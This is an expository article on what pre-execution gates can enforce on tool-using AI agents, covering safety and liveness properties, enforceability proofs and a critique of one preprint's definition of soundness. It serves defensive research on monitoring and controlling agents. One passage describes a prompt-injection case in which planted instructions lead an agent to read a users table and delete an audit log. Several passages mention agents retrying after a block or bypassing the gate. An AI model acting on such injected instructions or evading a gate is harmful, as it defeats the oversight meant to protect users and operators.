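# What a check before each action can enforce on an AI agent, and how irreversible actions limit it

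## Agents, action sequences and the gate between them

A pre-execution gate is software that inspects each action an AI agent proposes before it takes effect, and allows it, blocks it or replaces it with another. An AI agent here is a language model (a program trained to continue text) connected to tools that send email, move money, run commands or edit files. A gate matters most when an action's effect can't be undone, as when a recipient has already read an email, because a log only records the mistake after the harm is done.

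Operating systems have long placed a check, called the reference monitor, between a running program and the files and devices it tries to use. Since about 2000, computer scientists have worked on a theory of which rules such checks can enforce. The theory is harder to apply to AI agents because their actions carry arbitrary data, and some of the rules people want for them depend on what a piece of text means, which no exact test can determine.

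### The loop and the gap in it

A language model by itself produces only text. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for programmers using its Claude models, explains how that text leads to action. The programmer gives the model a list of tools and the form of input each one takes. To call a tool, the model outputs a structured request containing the tool's name and a set of arguments. The programmer's own code runs the operation, such as a database query or a file write, and sends the result back to the model, which uses it to produce its next output. This repeats until the model returns something other than a request, usually a final answer. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same process for that company's models and notes that one response may contain several calls. A gate has to check these one after another, since the first may change whether the second is acceptable.

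The gate sits between the agent's request and its execution. Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, use an example to show why this position matters. A user asks an agent to summarise customer feedback in which an attacker has planted instructions. These lead the model to request a database command that reads the table of users and then deletes the audit log. A monitoring product would record the command only after the attempt. The system in *AEGIS* holds the command until it has scanned the arguments and checked them against a set of rules.

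A gate can check only the actions that pass through it. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search and code execution, on its own servers, and these usually finish before the programmer's application receives anything, so a gate inside the application would come too late. Yuan and colleagues likewise exclude calls that an agent makes outside the software they have instrumented. *AgentBouncer* (2026) places the gate one level lower, at the system calls, which are the requests a running tool makes to the core of the operating system. There it can stop a harmful step inside a tool call that looked harmless at the level of the tool call. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) adopts the general principle of complete mediation from Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), which requires every sensitive action to be checked at the point of use. The theory of gates assumes complete mediation, and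 its results do not hold for an agent that can bypass the gate.

### Actions, traces and four policies

An action is one tool call with its arguments, such as transfer(Ana, 600). Changing the amount makes it a different action, so even an assistant with two tools has an unlimited number of possible actions. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) defines actions by a finite list of types, each with a fixed number of slots for data from a domain that may be infinite.

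A trace is a finite or infinite sequence of actions, and a prefix is a finite beginning of one. The trace transfer(Ana, 600), send_email(Ben, "Done"), transfer(Ana, 300) has four prefixes, counting the empty sequence and the whole trace. Some papers define traces more broadly. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), for example, also includes messages and tool results, but not the model's internal reasoning. Actions are enough for a gate, because only they change anything outside the conversation.

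Allowing infinite traces is useful because some rules have no deadline. If a rule requires something to happen "eventually", there is no particular moment when its time has run out, so the natural way to describe a violation is as an endless trace in which the thing never happens. No agent runs for ever, though, and *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) covers only finite sequences for more or less that reason.

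A policy is the set of traces that count as acceptable. (In machine learning, the word often means a trained model's decision rule, but not here.) Each trace passes or fails by itself. Ligatti and colleagues set apart some rules about information leaks, which compare one run of a program with other runs that might have happened, because a monitor can observe only the current run.

Ray uses the example of a single assistant that acts for a user through two tools, send_email(to, body) and transfer(to, amount). Three of the four policies below come from this example, and the fourth comes from his comparison of gates with more powerful monitors.

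- The private-data rule: no email that contains private data goes to a recipient who is not on the approved list.
- The daily cap: transfers to any one recipient on any one day add up to no more than a fixed sum, say 1,000.
- The revocation rule: once the user revokes the assistant's access, the assistant sends nothing more, neither email nor money.
- The confirmation rule: every payment has a confirmation somewhere after it.

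The private-data rule is easy to check in part, because looking up a recipient on a list is exact. The harder part is deciding whether a paragraph discloses something private, which depends on what the paragraph means. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* puts rules of that kind in a separate class that its monitors can't check.

To enforce the daily cap, the gate needs a record of earlier transfers. Suppose the assistant transfers 600 to Ana and 600 to Ben, both within the cap. A second transfer of 600 to Ana that day would take her total to 1,200 and exceed the cap, even though the call is identical to the first. The gate therefore keeps a running total for each recipient and each day, and Ray specifies that the date comes from a trusted clock. If the gate updated the total only after the tool returned a result, it could check two calls from the same response against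 the same old total and let both through. In *Agenra* (2026), a system for authorising agents' tool calls, the gate deducts from the quota before the tool runs.

To enforce the revocation rule, the gate needs to store only one fact. The user revokes access, so the revocation is not a tool call. It still belongs in the trace, as an event that the gate can record but not prevent.

For the confirmation rule, the assistant has one more tool, called confirm. The rule sets no limit on how many actions can come between a payment and its confirmation. Whether a payment satisfies this rule therefore depends on later actions, while the other three rules depend only on the current action and those before it.

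### What the gate decides, and from what

In Ray's definition a gate is a computable function of three inputs:

g(h, a, b) ∈ {allow, block, replace(a′)}

Here h is the sequence of actions already carried out, a is the proposed action, and b is a row of bits that answer a fixed list of yes-or-no questions about h and a, such as "Does this email contain private data?" If the gate allows a, the action takes effect and is added to h. If it blocks a, nothing happens and h stays the same. If it replaces a with another action a′, then a′ takes effect and is added to h instead.

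The theory first assumes that the answers in b come from an oracle, a source that is always correct. In practice they often have to come from a judge, a model that estimates whether the action has the property in question. A judge can err by letting a violating action through (a miss) or by causing the gate to stop a compliant one (a false block).

The gate has no access to the agent's later proposals or to the reasoning behind the current one. Blocked actions do not appear in h because they had no effect. Ray states that this part of the theory ignores the other consequences of a block, for example that the agent may try again by another route.

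Gates in actual use work in much the same way. Anthropic's *Intercept and control agent behavior with hooks* documents one for the company's agent software. A hook is a function, supplied by the programmer, that receives the tool's name and arguments before each tool call. It can return "allow" or "deny", with a reason that goes back to the model so that it does not simply retry. It can also return altered arguments. One example changes the path of every file the agent tries to write so that the file lands in a sandbox, a directory set apart for the purpose. *LEANGUARD* (2026) takes replacement further by searching for an edit of the agent's own call that keeps the user's intent, and proving that the edited call is admissible. Under the daily cap, a gate could turn the second transfer(Ana, 600) into transfer(Ana, 400), though the user may not want Ana to get only part of the money.

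Many gates can also ask a person to decide. In *Agentao* (2026) the possible outcomes are allow, prompt and deny, and Yuan and colleagues have a "pending" state in which a reviewer has up to five minutes to choose. During that time, no tool runs and the model receives no further calls. The review is therefore a slow way of reaching one of the ordinary decisions rather than a fourth decision, and the gate still settles each action before the next one. Edit automata, an older and more powerful kind of monitor, can set a payment aside, let the agent carry on, and release the payment three actions later, but a gate by definition cannot.

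### Soundness and transparency

Ligatti and colleagues define a monitor as enforcing a policy when it is both sound and transparent. A gate is sound if the actions it carries out obey the policy, whatever the agent proposes. It is transparent if, whenever the proposed trace obeys the policy, it carries out each action unchanged and as it is proposed.

Either requirement is trivial to meet without the other. A gate that blocks everything is sound for all four of the assistant's rules, because the assistant then leaks no data, exceeds no cap and makes no unconfirmed payments. Ligatti and colleagues observe that a monitor that outputs nothing can enforce any property if only soundness is required, "but often not in a useful manner". (They assume that the empty sequence satisfies every policy, which would be false for a rule requiring the assistant to send a report each morning.) A gate that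 allows everything is transparent for every policy, since it never alters anything, but it is sound only for a policy that the agent could not violate.

Ligatti and colleagues also define a looser standard that drops the "in step" requirement. The monitor may output a different sequence if it is equivalent to the original, such as one that opens two files in the other order. They recommend the strict standard where any delay would change what the program does, as is usual in interactive programs that need an action to return a value before they continue. An agent loop is such a program, because the model's next request depends on the result of the last one. If a payment is still waiting in a queue, the agent has either no result to work from or a made-up one.

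Measurements on real systems show roughly how the two requirements conflict. In *Guardrails as Infrastructure*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) replayed recorded tool use with injected faults and misuse, in 225 runs under five increasingly strict sets of rules. From the loosest set to the strictest, the share of violations prevented rose from 0 to 68.1%, while task success fell from 35.6% to 6.7%. Task success is only a rough measure of transparency, because a run may also fail when the gate rightly stops it.

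Yuan and colleagues report a better trade-off. Their gate blocked all 48 attacks in a suite they had assembled and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 benign calls, all six of them legitimate database queries with an "or" in their conditions. Flagging those queries means the gate is not transparent in the strict sense. Blocking the 48 attacks does not establish soundness, which covers every sequence of proposals that an agent could make. That would take a proof about the gate, because no finite test can cover every sequence.

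In 2000 Fred Schneider gave the first substantial account of which policies a monitor can enforce on ordinary programs. His monitors could only halt the program, whereas an agent carries on after a gate blocks an action. According to Ray's theorem, a sound and transparent gate can enforce exactly the safety properties, provided that it can work out whether a given prefix is still acceptable. A safety property is a policy whose every violation shows up in some finite prefix that no continuation can repair. On that account the daily cap and the revocation rule are enforceable, and so is the private-data rule if the answers about private data are correct. The confirmation rule is not enforceable, and Ray attributes this to the irreversibility of the payment. If he is right, a more capable model in the agent or in the judge would not change that limit.

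## Safety properties: rules whose violation shows in a finite record

An auditor who reads the payments assistant's log while the assistant is still running can tell whether it has exceeded the daily cap. The auditor can't establish a breach of the confirmation rule from the same log, because a missing confirmation may still come. Leslie Lamport introduced the terms safety and liveness for this difference in 1977, in work on programs that run several processes at once. A safety property holds if some bad thing never happens, and a liveness property holds if some good thing eventually happens. A safety property isn't necessarily desirable, since "never warn the user" is also one.

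Lamport later gave a formal definition of safety, and Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave one of liveness.

### Good and bad prefixes

Let P be a policy, let u be a finite trace, and let ut be the trace u followed by t, where t may be finite, infinite or empty.

- u is a bad prefix for P if ut ∉ P for every t.
- u is a good prefix for P if ut ∈ P for at least one t.
- P is a safety property if every trace outside P begins with some bad prefix.
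- P is a liveness property if every finite trace is a good prefix for P.

These definitions cover both finite and infinite traces, as does Lamport's definition of safety in the form Schneider repeats in *Enforceable Security Policies*. Alpern and Schneider allow only infinite traces, and represent a program that stops by repeating its final state forever. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) gives a translation between the two conventions under which the definitions agree.

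Whether a prefix is bad depends on the whole sequence, not just its last action, as with the second transfer of 600 to Ana. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives a very small example with two actions, a and b. The acceptable traces are the empty one, a alone and b alone, so the prefix ab is bad even though each action is acceptable by itself.

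A prefix can also be bad before the agent has visibly broken anything. Suppose a confirmation counts as a message, so the revocation rule forbids sending one after the user revokes access. The prefix "pay, revoke" is good for the revocation rule alone, because the assistant can send no more messages, and good for the confirmation rule alone, because a confirmation can still follow. It is bad for the two rules together, because the assistant must either send a forbidden message or leave the payment unconfirmed.

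Alpern and Schneider define liveness so that a liveness property can't rule out any finite trace. They argue that if no continuation could make some finite trace acceptable, reaching that trace would be a bad thing, and the policy would be in part a safety property. They also considered a narrower definition by A. P. Sistla, under which appending any acceptable trace to any finite one must give an acceptable trace. The confirmation rule doesn't meet this definition. A trace with no payments and no confirmations obeys the rule, but appending it to a single payment leaves that payment unconfirmed for ever. Alpern and Schneider kept the broader definition because they thought rules of the form "every event of one kind is eventually followed by an event of another" were clearly liveness properties.

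### Safety properties as closed sets

An equivalent definition of safety uses limits and is often easier to use in proofs. When each prefix in a sequence u₁, u₂, u₃, … equals or extends the one before, the sequence's limit is the shortest trace that begins with all of them. The limit is infinite if the prefixes keep growing. A policy is a safety property exactly when it contains the limit of every such sequence of good prefixes.

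To prove the first direction, suppose P is a safety property and some good prefixes u₁, u₂, … have a limit x outside P. Then x begins with a bad prefix. Some uₙ is at least as long as that bad prefix and therefore begins with it, so uₙ is also bad, which contradicts the assumption. For the other direction, suppose P contains all these limits and x lies outside P. If every prefix of x were good, x would be their limit and would belong to P. So some prefix of x is bad.

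The confirmation rule fails this test. Consider the prefixes

pay; pay, read; pay, read, read; pay, read, read, read; …

Each is good, because the assistant could confirm the payment next. Their limit, a payment followed by reading forever, violates the rule. This can't happen with the daily cap. If the running totals stay within the cap in every finite prefix, they stay within it throughout the infinite trace, because every point in the trace falls within some prefix.

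Alpern and Schneider credit Gordon Plotkin with the geometric version of this idea, which applies to infinite traces. Two traces are close if they differ only after a long common beginning. For example, their distance can be 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of actions they share before they first differ. Safety properties are then the closed sets, which contain every trace that their members come arbitrarily close to. Liveness properties are the dense sets, which have members arbitrarily close to every trace. Only the policy that allows every trace is both a safety property and a liveness property.

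The intersection of two closed sets is closed, so a company that imposes the daily cap and the revocation rule together still imposes a safety property. Two liveness properties together may not form a liveness property. For example, "from some point on, the assistant only reads" and "from some point on, the assistant only writes" are both liveness properties, but no infinite trace satisfies both.

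### Every policy splits in two

Many policies are neither safety nor liveness properties. Alpern and Schneider give the example of a rule that one kind of event must eventually happen, and that only another kind may happen until then. For an assistant, this could be "send the report eventually, and only read files until then". Any record that shows a transfer before the report is a bad prefix, so the rule isn't a liveness property. An assistant that reads files forever also violates the rule, but its record has no bad prefix, so the rule isn't a safety property either.

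Alpern and Schneider proved that every policy is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses closed and dense sets, but prefixes alone are enough to check the same construction.

1. Given a policy P, let S be the set of traces all of whose prefixes are good for P. S is a safety property, in fact the smallest one that contains P.
2. Let L contain every trace in P together with every trace outside S.
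3. A trace that is in both S and L must be in P, and every trace in P is in both. So P = S ∩ L.
4. L is a liveness property. If a finite trace u is good for P, some continuation leads into P and hence into L. If u is bad for P, every continuation lies outside S and hence in L.

In the report example, S forbids the assistant from doing anything except reading before it sends the report, but allows it to read forever without sending anything. The requirement to send the report comes from L. For the confirmation rule, every finite trace is good, so S contains all traces and forbids nothing.

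The combined policy of revocation and confirmation is less obvious to split. One way is to take the revocation rule as the safety property and the confirmation rule as the liveness property, since their intersection is the policy. The construction above gives a stricter S, which also excludes any trace in which the user revokes access while a payment awaits confirmation. S must exclude these traces to account for every bad prefix, including "pay, revoke".

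Splitting a policy is informative mainly because S is the smallest safety property that contains the policy. Alpern and Schneider also showed that, as long as there are at least two possible states, every policy is the intersection of two liveness properties. Even the daily cap can be described this way, but that description would not help anyone detect a breach.

### Which rules have a bad prefix

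To show that a rule is a safety property, one must find a bad prefix for every possible violation. The table gives the shortest bad prefix for each of seven rules. The last two rules are Schneider's and concern a resource that several users or programs share.

| Rule | Class | Shortest bad prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Daily cap of 1,000 per recipient | Safety | transfer(Ana, 1001) |
| Nothing sent after revocation | Safety | the revocation, then one email or transfer |
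| Confirmation before payment | Safety | one payment |
| Confirmation within five further actions | Safety | one payment, then five actions that are not confirmations |
| Confirmation some time after payment | Liveness | none |
| Availability within a maximum waiting time | Safety | one wait longer than the maximum |
| Availability without a limit | Liveness | none |

A violation may take much longer to appear than the shortest one. An assistant that sends Ana 1 at a time reaches a bad prefix only on its 1,001st transfer of the day. The definition requires each violation to happen at some definite point, but it doesn't limit how late that point can be.

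The three confirmation rules would give a business quite different things, though they sound similar. Under "confirmation before payment", the confirmation is an authorisation, meaning somebody has agreed to pay a supplier's invoice before the money leaves. An auditor can identify a breach from the log up to the moment of payment.

The rule "confirmation some time after payment" sets no deadline, so a payment that has gone a year without confirmation has not yet broken it, because the confirmation could still come. An unconfirmed payment becomes a definite violation only once the company shuts the assistant down for good, and by then the assistant can no longer confirm it.

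Requiring confirmation "within five further actions" restores a definite point at which the rule is broken. Raising the number to fifty or five thousand would only postpone that point. The rule limits how much else the assistant can do while a payment is unconfirmed. It doesn't protect the money as prior authorisation does, because the payment has gone out before the count begins.

The classification in the table applies to the rule in the form "no payment is followed by five further actions without a confirmation among them". An assistant that makes a payment and then does nothing never breaks this rule, because it never reaches the fifth action. If the company instead counts a trace that ends with an unconfirmed payment as a violation, the rule is no longer a safety property, because the assistant could have carried on and confirmed. Idle steps solve this problem only if they count towards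 the five. A company that wants to catch an assistant that stops without confirming needs a limit in hours rather than actions, with the passing of time recorded in the trace.

Schneider's two availability rules differ in the same way. If availability means only that nobody is denied a resource for ever, then no prefix is bad, because any finite trace can continue with the waiting user getting access, however long the wait so far. The other rule, which Virgil Gligor defined in 1984, forbids any denial longer than a fixed maximum waiting time. Every violation of it shows in a finite trace, at the moment somebody's wait passes the maximum.

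### Requirements that compare several runs

For all of these rules, one complete trace is enough to decide whether that trace is acceptable, but some requirements also depend on other possible traces. Suppose an assistant reads a confidential bit, 1 if a merger will go ahead and 0 if it won't, and then publishes a 0 or a 1. In one run it reads 1 and publishes 1. Whether it has revealed anything depends on what it could have published if it had read 0. If it always publishes 1, readers learn nothing about the merger, but if it copies the bit, they learn whether the merger will go ahead. The observed run is the same in both cases.

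*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a similar example, which implies that no set of acceptable traces can express the requirement. The requirement is that the possible outputs, regardless of how likely each one is, be independent of a secret bit. The first system may output 0, 1 or the secret bit, and nothing determines in advance which of these it will output. It meets the requirement because either output can occur with either secret. A set of acceptable traces would therefore have to include all four combinations of secret and output. A second system, which always outputs the secret, can produce only two of these combinations. Both are in the set, so this system would pass too, even though it always reveals the secret.

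Clarkson and Schneider therefore define a hyperproperty as a set of sets of traces. Let T be the set of all traces that a system can produce. The system satisfies a policy P on single traces if T ⊆ P, meaning that each trace is acceptable. It satisfies a hyperproperty H if T ∈ H, meaning that the traces are acceptable as a set. For example, noninterference, a standard definition of secrecy, requires that for every trace the system can produce, it can also produce one with the same public inputs and outputs but no confidential inputs. An observer who sees only the public part then can't tell whether there were any confidential inputs.

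Some rules unrelated to secrecy are also hyperproperties. A rule that the mean response time in each run be under one second applies to single traces, but a rule that the mean over all runs be under one second is a hyperproperty, because a slow run may be acceptable if the others are fast. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a rule that the cryptographic keys used across all runs be uniformly distributed.

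Programmers can sometimes check a hyperproperty before a system runs. *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA)* describes a method called self-composition, which turns certain hyperproperties of a system into ordinary properties of a derived system. In the simplest case, the derived system is two copies of the original running side by side, so a comparison between two runs of the original becomes a property of a single run of the derived system. The method requires a description of everything the system might do, which a monitor watching a single run does not have.

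Blocking actions can breach a secrecy requirement, even though, as Schneider points out, ruling out further traces never breaches a safety property. Clarkson and Schneider's first system, for example, breaches secrecy if it loses the two combinations in which output and secret differ. Similarly, if a monitor stops a routine email only when a merger is planned, the recipient can infer the merger from the email's absence.

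According to Schneider, monitors meant to prevent information flow enforce a stronger policy, which rules out the flow but also forbids some executions that contain no flow. Some of these stronger policies are safety properties. One of his examples forbids sending any message after reading a file. Its shortest bad prefix is a file read followed by a send, so a monitor needs to remember only whether a read has occurred. But the rule also stops messages that have nothing to do with the file.

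The assistant's private-data rule also concerns single traces, since it judges each email by its text and recipient, and it is not a stronger policy in Schneider's sense. An assistant could obey it and still reveal the merger to an outsider by sending one harmless email if the merger is going ahead and a different harmless one if it isn't.

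## What a gate can enforce: the theorem and its proof

The first results on enforcement concerned monitors whose only remedy was to end the program just before it broke the policy. In 2000, Schneider derived three conditions that a policy must meet for such a monitor to enforce it.

1. The policy judges each run by itself, because the monitor has access only to the current run.
2. If a finite trace violates the policy, so does every continuation of it. The program might stop at any point, so the monitor has to prevent a violating trace even where some continuation would have complied.
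3. Every violating run already violates the policy at some finite point, because the monitor must end the run after finitely many steps or not at all.

A policy that meets all three conditions is a safety property. By condition 3, any trace that violates the policy has a finite prefix that also violates it. By condition 2, every continuation of that prefix violates the policy too, so the prefix is bad.

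One of Schneider's examples, from electronic commerce, is close to the confirmation rule. Once a customer has paid, a policy can forbid the seller to do anything except deliver the service, and a monitor can enforce this by halting the seller's program at the first step that isn't part of delivery. But the monitor can't guarantee delivery. The seller may stop after taking the money, and however long the customer has waited, the record so far doesn't rule out later delivery.

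A halting monitor also can't enforce some safety properties. If Gligor's limit on waiting time is measured in seconds, the trace must record time. Halting the program doesn't stop the clock, so the wait still exceeds the limit. Halting works if the limit is measured in program steps, because a halted program takes no further steps. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, built this difference into the theory by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

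Ligatti and colleagues gave an exact result in 2005 for a model in which the monitor can prevent every action. Their halting monitor, which they call a truncation automaton, takes the program's actions one at a time and either accepts the action or ends the run. It can enforce a policy P soundly, and leave every acceptable trace unchanged, if and only if

- P is a safety property,
- the empty trace belongs to P, and
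- an algorithm can decide, for any finite trace, whether it belongs to P.

The condition on the empty trace excludes only one safety property, the policy that forbids everything, including doing nothing. No monitor can produce an acceptable output for that policy. Every other safety property contains at least one trace, so it also contains that trace's prefixes, including the empty trace.

We can also state the condition on algorithms in terms of good prefixes, because the good prefixes of a safety property are exactly the finite traces that belong to it. A finite trace in the policy is good because extending it by nothing leaves it in the policy. A finite trace outside the policy begins with a bad prefix, so it is also bad.

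### Blocking one action and going on

When a gate refuses an agent's action, the run continues and the agent can propose something else. Ray's 2026 theorem, from a single-author preprint under review, covers monitors of this kind. Its general form follows.

*A gate can enforce a nonempty policy P soundly and transparently if and only if P is a safety property and, given the answers to the oracle questions, an algorithm can decide whether a finite trace is a good prefix for P.*

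Ray also proves a narrower version for gates built as a particular kind of automaton, with registers for data and counters for running totals.

Apart from the oracle questions, the same policies are enforceable under this theorem and the 2005 one, because a safety property is nonempty exactly when it contains the empty trace, and its good prefixes are its finite members. So being able to continue after a refusal doesn't make any more policies enforceable, but it does make a large difference to the agent's work. A halting monitor would end the run at a second transfer of 600 to Ana, while a gate would refuse that transfer and still let the assistant pay Ben.

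Schneider considered a monitor that notifies the program of a refused step and lets it try another. He found that the class of enforceable policies stays the same if the monitor may choose between notifying and halting, but shrinks if it must always notify. His example is the waiting-time limit counted in steps, where halting is sometimes the only way to stay within the limit. The class does not shrink for Ray's gates, because a blocked action leaves no trace in the record. A gate can block every proposal from some point on, which produces the same record as halting the program.

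Other parts of the theorem have older sources too. In *More Enforceable Security Policies*, Bauer, Ligatti and Walker (2002) described suppression automata, which drop individual actions and let the program continue, but they considered only finite runs. The 2005 theorem covers infinite runs and allows an infinite set of actions, which is enough to include transfers of any whole amount to any named recipient. Ray combines blocking with a finite description of how a gate handles unbounded data, and adds a fixed list of yes-or-no questions that an oracle answers. He says the classical theory of enforcement comes from earlier work, and claims only the combination as his own.

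The theorem assumes that the oracle questions can be answered, however hard that is. If the list includes "Does this email contain private data?", an algorithm can decide the good prefixes of the private-data rule with one question and one lookup per email. If the list included "Is this sequence still acceptable?", an algorithm could decide the good prefixes of every policy, but a programmer would learn nothing from the theorem about how to build the gate. The theorem is therefore more informative when the questions are easier to answer. It also requires each answer to depend only on the actions already carried out and the action now proposed, and the proof relies on this.

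### Why every such policy has a gate

Suppose P is a nonempty safety property and an algorithm decides which finite traces are good prefixes for P. Let h again be the sequence of actions already carried out and a the proposed action. The gate allows a if ha is a good prefix, and blocks a otherwise.

1. The empty trace is good, because P contains at least one trace. The gate adds an action only when the result is good, so every prefix of what it carries out is good.
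2. The gate is sound. If it carries out infinitely many actions, the trace is the limit of good prefixes, and a safety property contains all such limits. If it carries out only finitely many, the trace is itself a good prefix and so belongs to P.
3. The gate is transparent. If the proposed trace belongs to P, all its prefixes are good. The gate therefore allows the first action, then the second after the first, and so on, and never alters anything.

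Under the daily cap of 1,000, suppose h is transfer(Ana, 600). A second transfer(Ana, 600) would make a bad prefix, so the gate blocks it and h doesn't change. If the assistant then proposes transfer(Ana, 400), the gate allows it and blocks every further payment to Ana that day. Even if the assistant proposes nothing else, the record obeys the policy, because transfers totaling exactly 1,000 are within the cap.

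### Why no other policy has one

The confirmation rule shows what goes wrong when a policy isn't a safety property. Suppose a gate enforces the rule soundly and transparently, and an agent proposes "pay" forever and never confirms.

At the first proposal, h is empty and a is a payment. The gate would receive the same input from an agent that was about to pay, confirm and stop. That agent's trace obeys the rule, so transparency requires the gate to allow the payment. At the second proposal, h contains one payment and a is another. The input is the same as in the compliant trace pay, pay, confirm, so the gate must allow the second payment too. In general, the nth payment is also the nth action of a compliant trace of n payments followed by a confirmation, so the gate must allow every payment. The result is an endless series of payments with no confirmation, which breaks the rule, so the gate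 isn't sound after all.

The agent doesn't need to be cunning to do this, because the sequence is fixed in advance. Ray's gates don't record blocked proposals, but a fuller memory wouldn't help because no proposals are blocked here.

The general proof has the same form. Let g be a gate that is sound and transparent for P.

1. *The gate allows every action of a good prefix.* If u is good, some trace ut belongs to P. When the agent proposes ut, transparency makes g allow the actions of u one after another. Each of these decisions depends only on the actions already carried out, the proposed action and the oracle's answers about them. So g makes the same decisions whenever the agent proposes u, whatever comes afterwards.
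2. *The gate carries out any trace whose prefixes are all good.* Let x be such a trace, finite or infinite, and let the agent propose it. By step 1, g allows each action in turn.
3. *P is a safety property.* Since g is sound and carries out x, x belongs to P. Hence P contains every trace whose prefixes are all good. Put the other way round, every trace outside P has a bad prefix.
4. *An algorithm can decide which prefixes are good.* Given a finite trace u, feed its actions to g together with the oracle's answers, and report "good" if g allows all of them. If u is good, g does so by step 1. If g allows all of u, the agent might stop there, so soundness puts u in P and u is good.

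Step 1 would fail if the oracle could answer questions about the future. For example, h and a are identical at the first step of the endless series of payments and of the trace pay, confirm. But the answer to "Will the agent confirm this payment?" is no in the endless series and yes in the other trace. A gate that had this answer could allow the payment in one case and block it in the other.

The proof assumes that the gate must decide on each action before it checks the next, and that an action stays in the trace once carried out. Ray describes the result as a consequence of irreversibility, but the same argument applies to any action that the trace records permanently, even if a later action could undo its effect in the world, as when a bank returns a payment.

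### A gap in the preprint's definition of soundness

In the proof above, a gate is sound if the trace it carries out obeys the policy. Ray's weaker definition requires only that no finite prefix of that trace is bad. The two definitions are equivalent for safety properties, because a trace without bad prefixes obeys the policy. They differ for other policies, which the "only if" half of his theorem is about.

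The confirmation rule has no bad prefixes, so on Ray's wording a gate that allows everything is sound for the rule. The gate is also transparent, since it alters nothing. It would therefore enforce the rule, although by the theorem no gate can. More generally, for any nonempty policy P whose good prefixes an algorithm can decide, a gate that allows only good prefixes meets Ray's definition, although it actually enforces S, the smallest safety property that contains P.

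The last step of his proof has the same problem. The proof takes a trace x outside P that P's members come arbitrarily close to, and shows that the gate would carry out all of x. It then uses a bad prefix of x to contradict soundness. But x has no bad prefix, because P's members come arbitrarily close to x and so each prefix of x has a continuation in P. The extended version of the preprint, which contains the full proofs, includes both the definition and this step.

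Ray introduces the definition with the remark that "policies here are safety properties", and he words it this way so that it still makes sense when a gate blocks every proposal from some point on. Such a gate carries out only finitely many actions, but his policies contain only infinite traces, so the question of whether its trace belongs to the policy has no proper answer.

The theorem holds if soundness also requires every infinite trace that the gate carries out to belong to P. The trace x then contradicts soundness, because the gate carries it out and it lies outside P. The other half of the theorem needs no change, because every infinite trace carried out by the gate built there is already in P.

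Finite runs also need a convention, and two are reasonable. Ligatti and colleagues let policies contain finite traces and treat a stopped run as complete, so it must belong to the policy like any other run. The proofs above do the same. One can instead keep Ray's policies of infinite traces and treat a stopped run as unfinished, so it is acceptable if it is a good prefix. The proof still works with small changes. Steps 2 and 3 concern only infinite traces, and in step 4 a sequence the gate allows is good because soundness still forbids bad prefixes.

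Whether stopped runs count as complete or unfinished matters for a single payment followed by nothing. If they count as complete, that trace breaks the confirmation rule, and one payment is enough to show that no gate can enforce the rule. If they count as unfinished, the trace is still acceptable. Ray's counterexample is a payment followed by endless idle steps. Idle steps have no external effect, so his definitions remove them from the trace, leaving only the payment, which he has no grounds to call a violation. The endless series of payments avoids this problem because it breaks the rule under both conventions.

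Treating stopped runs as complete also makes it easier to combine gates. Schneider showed that halting monitors run together enforce all their policies. The same holds for gates for safety properties if an action takes effect only when every gate allows it, because a finite trace that belongs to each policy belongs to their intersection. This can fail when policies contain only infinite traces. Suppose one policy permits only reads after the first payment and another permits only writes after it. A single payment is a good prefix for each policy, but no infinite trace that starts with it satisfies both. Two separate gates would therefore allow the payment, although it is a bad prefix for the combined policy.

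### What happens without transparency

A company that needs payments confirmed can replace the confirmation rule with a stricter policy that is a safety property, if it accepts some false blocks. Schneider noted that a monitor that enforces a policy P′ also prevents all violations of P whenever P′ ⊆ P. Bauer and colleagues call this conservative enforcement, meaning that the monitor is sound but may alter traces that were already acceptable.

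The company could require each payment to be confirmed within the next five actions. After a payment, the gate would allow up to four other actions and then block everything except a confirmation. It would never allow an infinite trace in which a payment stays unconfirmed. However, it would also block some traces that obey the original rule. If an assistant were going to read six documents after a payment and then confirm it, the gate would block the fifth document.

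The assistant may also never confirm. The gate then blocks all its other proposals forever, and the payment stays unconfirmed. If stopped runs count as complete, this is a violation. The only sound gates are then those that allow no payments, because an agent could stop immediately after any payment the gate allows.

Another way to relax transparency is to let the output differ from the proposals as long as the two are equivalent. Ligatti and colleagues showed that a halting monitor can then enforce some policies that aren't safety properties. Suppose a policy permits a program only to open a file and close it again, and doing so counts as equivalent to doing nothing. The policy isn't a safety property, because "open" alone violates it but "open, close" obeys it. A monitor that halts the program at its first action still enforces the policy, because the empty output is equivalent to every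 acceptable trace. Ligatti and colleagues expect such cases to be uncommon on practical systems.

It helps much more to drop the requirement that the monitor carry out each action as the agent proposes it, because an edit automaton can then hold each payment until its confirmation arrives.

### Random decisions, replacements and human reviewers

Randomising the gate does not help with the endless series of payments. Ray considers randomised gates that must be sound with probability one against every agent strategy and transparent with probability one for every compliant trace. For each n, the first n payments begin a compliant trace, so the gate allows all of them with probability one. Because countably many events of probability one also occur together with probability one, the gate almost surely carries out the whole series.

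Allowing the gate a small chance of error changes little. Suppose it alters any given compliant trace with probability at most 1%. Then for each n, it allows the first n payments with probability at least 99%. These events shrink as n grows, and their intersection is the event that the gate allows every payment and so lets the violation through. That event therefore also has probability at least 99%.

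Replacing actions doesn't enlarge the class either. Under transparency, the gate can't replace anything in a compliant trace, and each payment in the series might still belong to one. Replacing a payment with something different therefore fails transparency, as Ray points out, and replacing it with an equivalent one still sends the money. Bauer and colleagues proved a stronger result for finite runs in 2002. Their insertion automata can add any number of actions before the program's next one, but if they must leave compliant traces untouched, and the program might perform any sequence of actions, they too can enforce only safety properties. The difficulty arises when a finite trace violates the policy but has a compliant continuation. If the automaton accepts the trace's last action, the program may stop there, leaving the policy violated. If it inserts something or halts the program instead,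 it may be interfering with a program that was about to comply.

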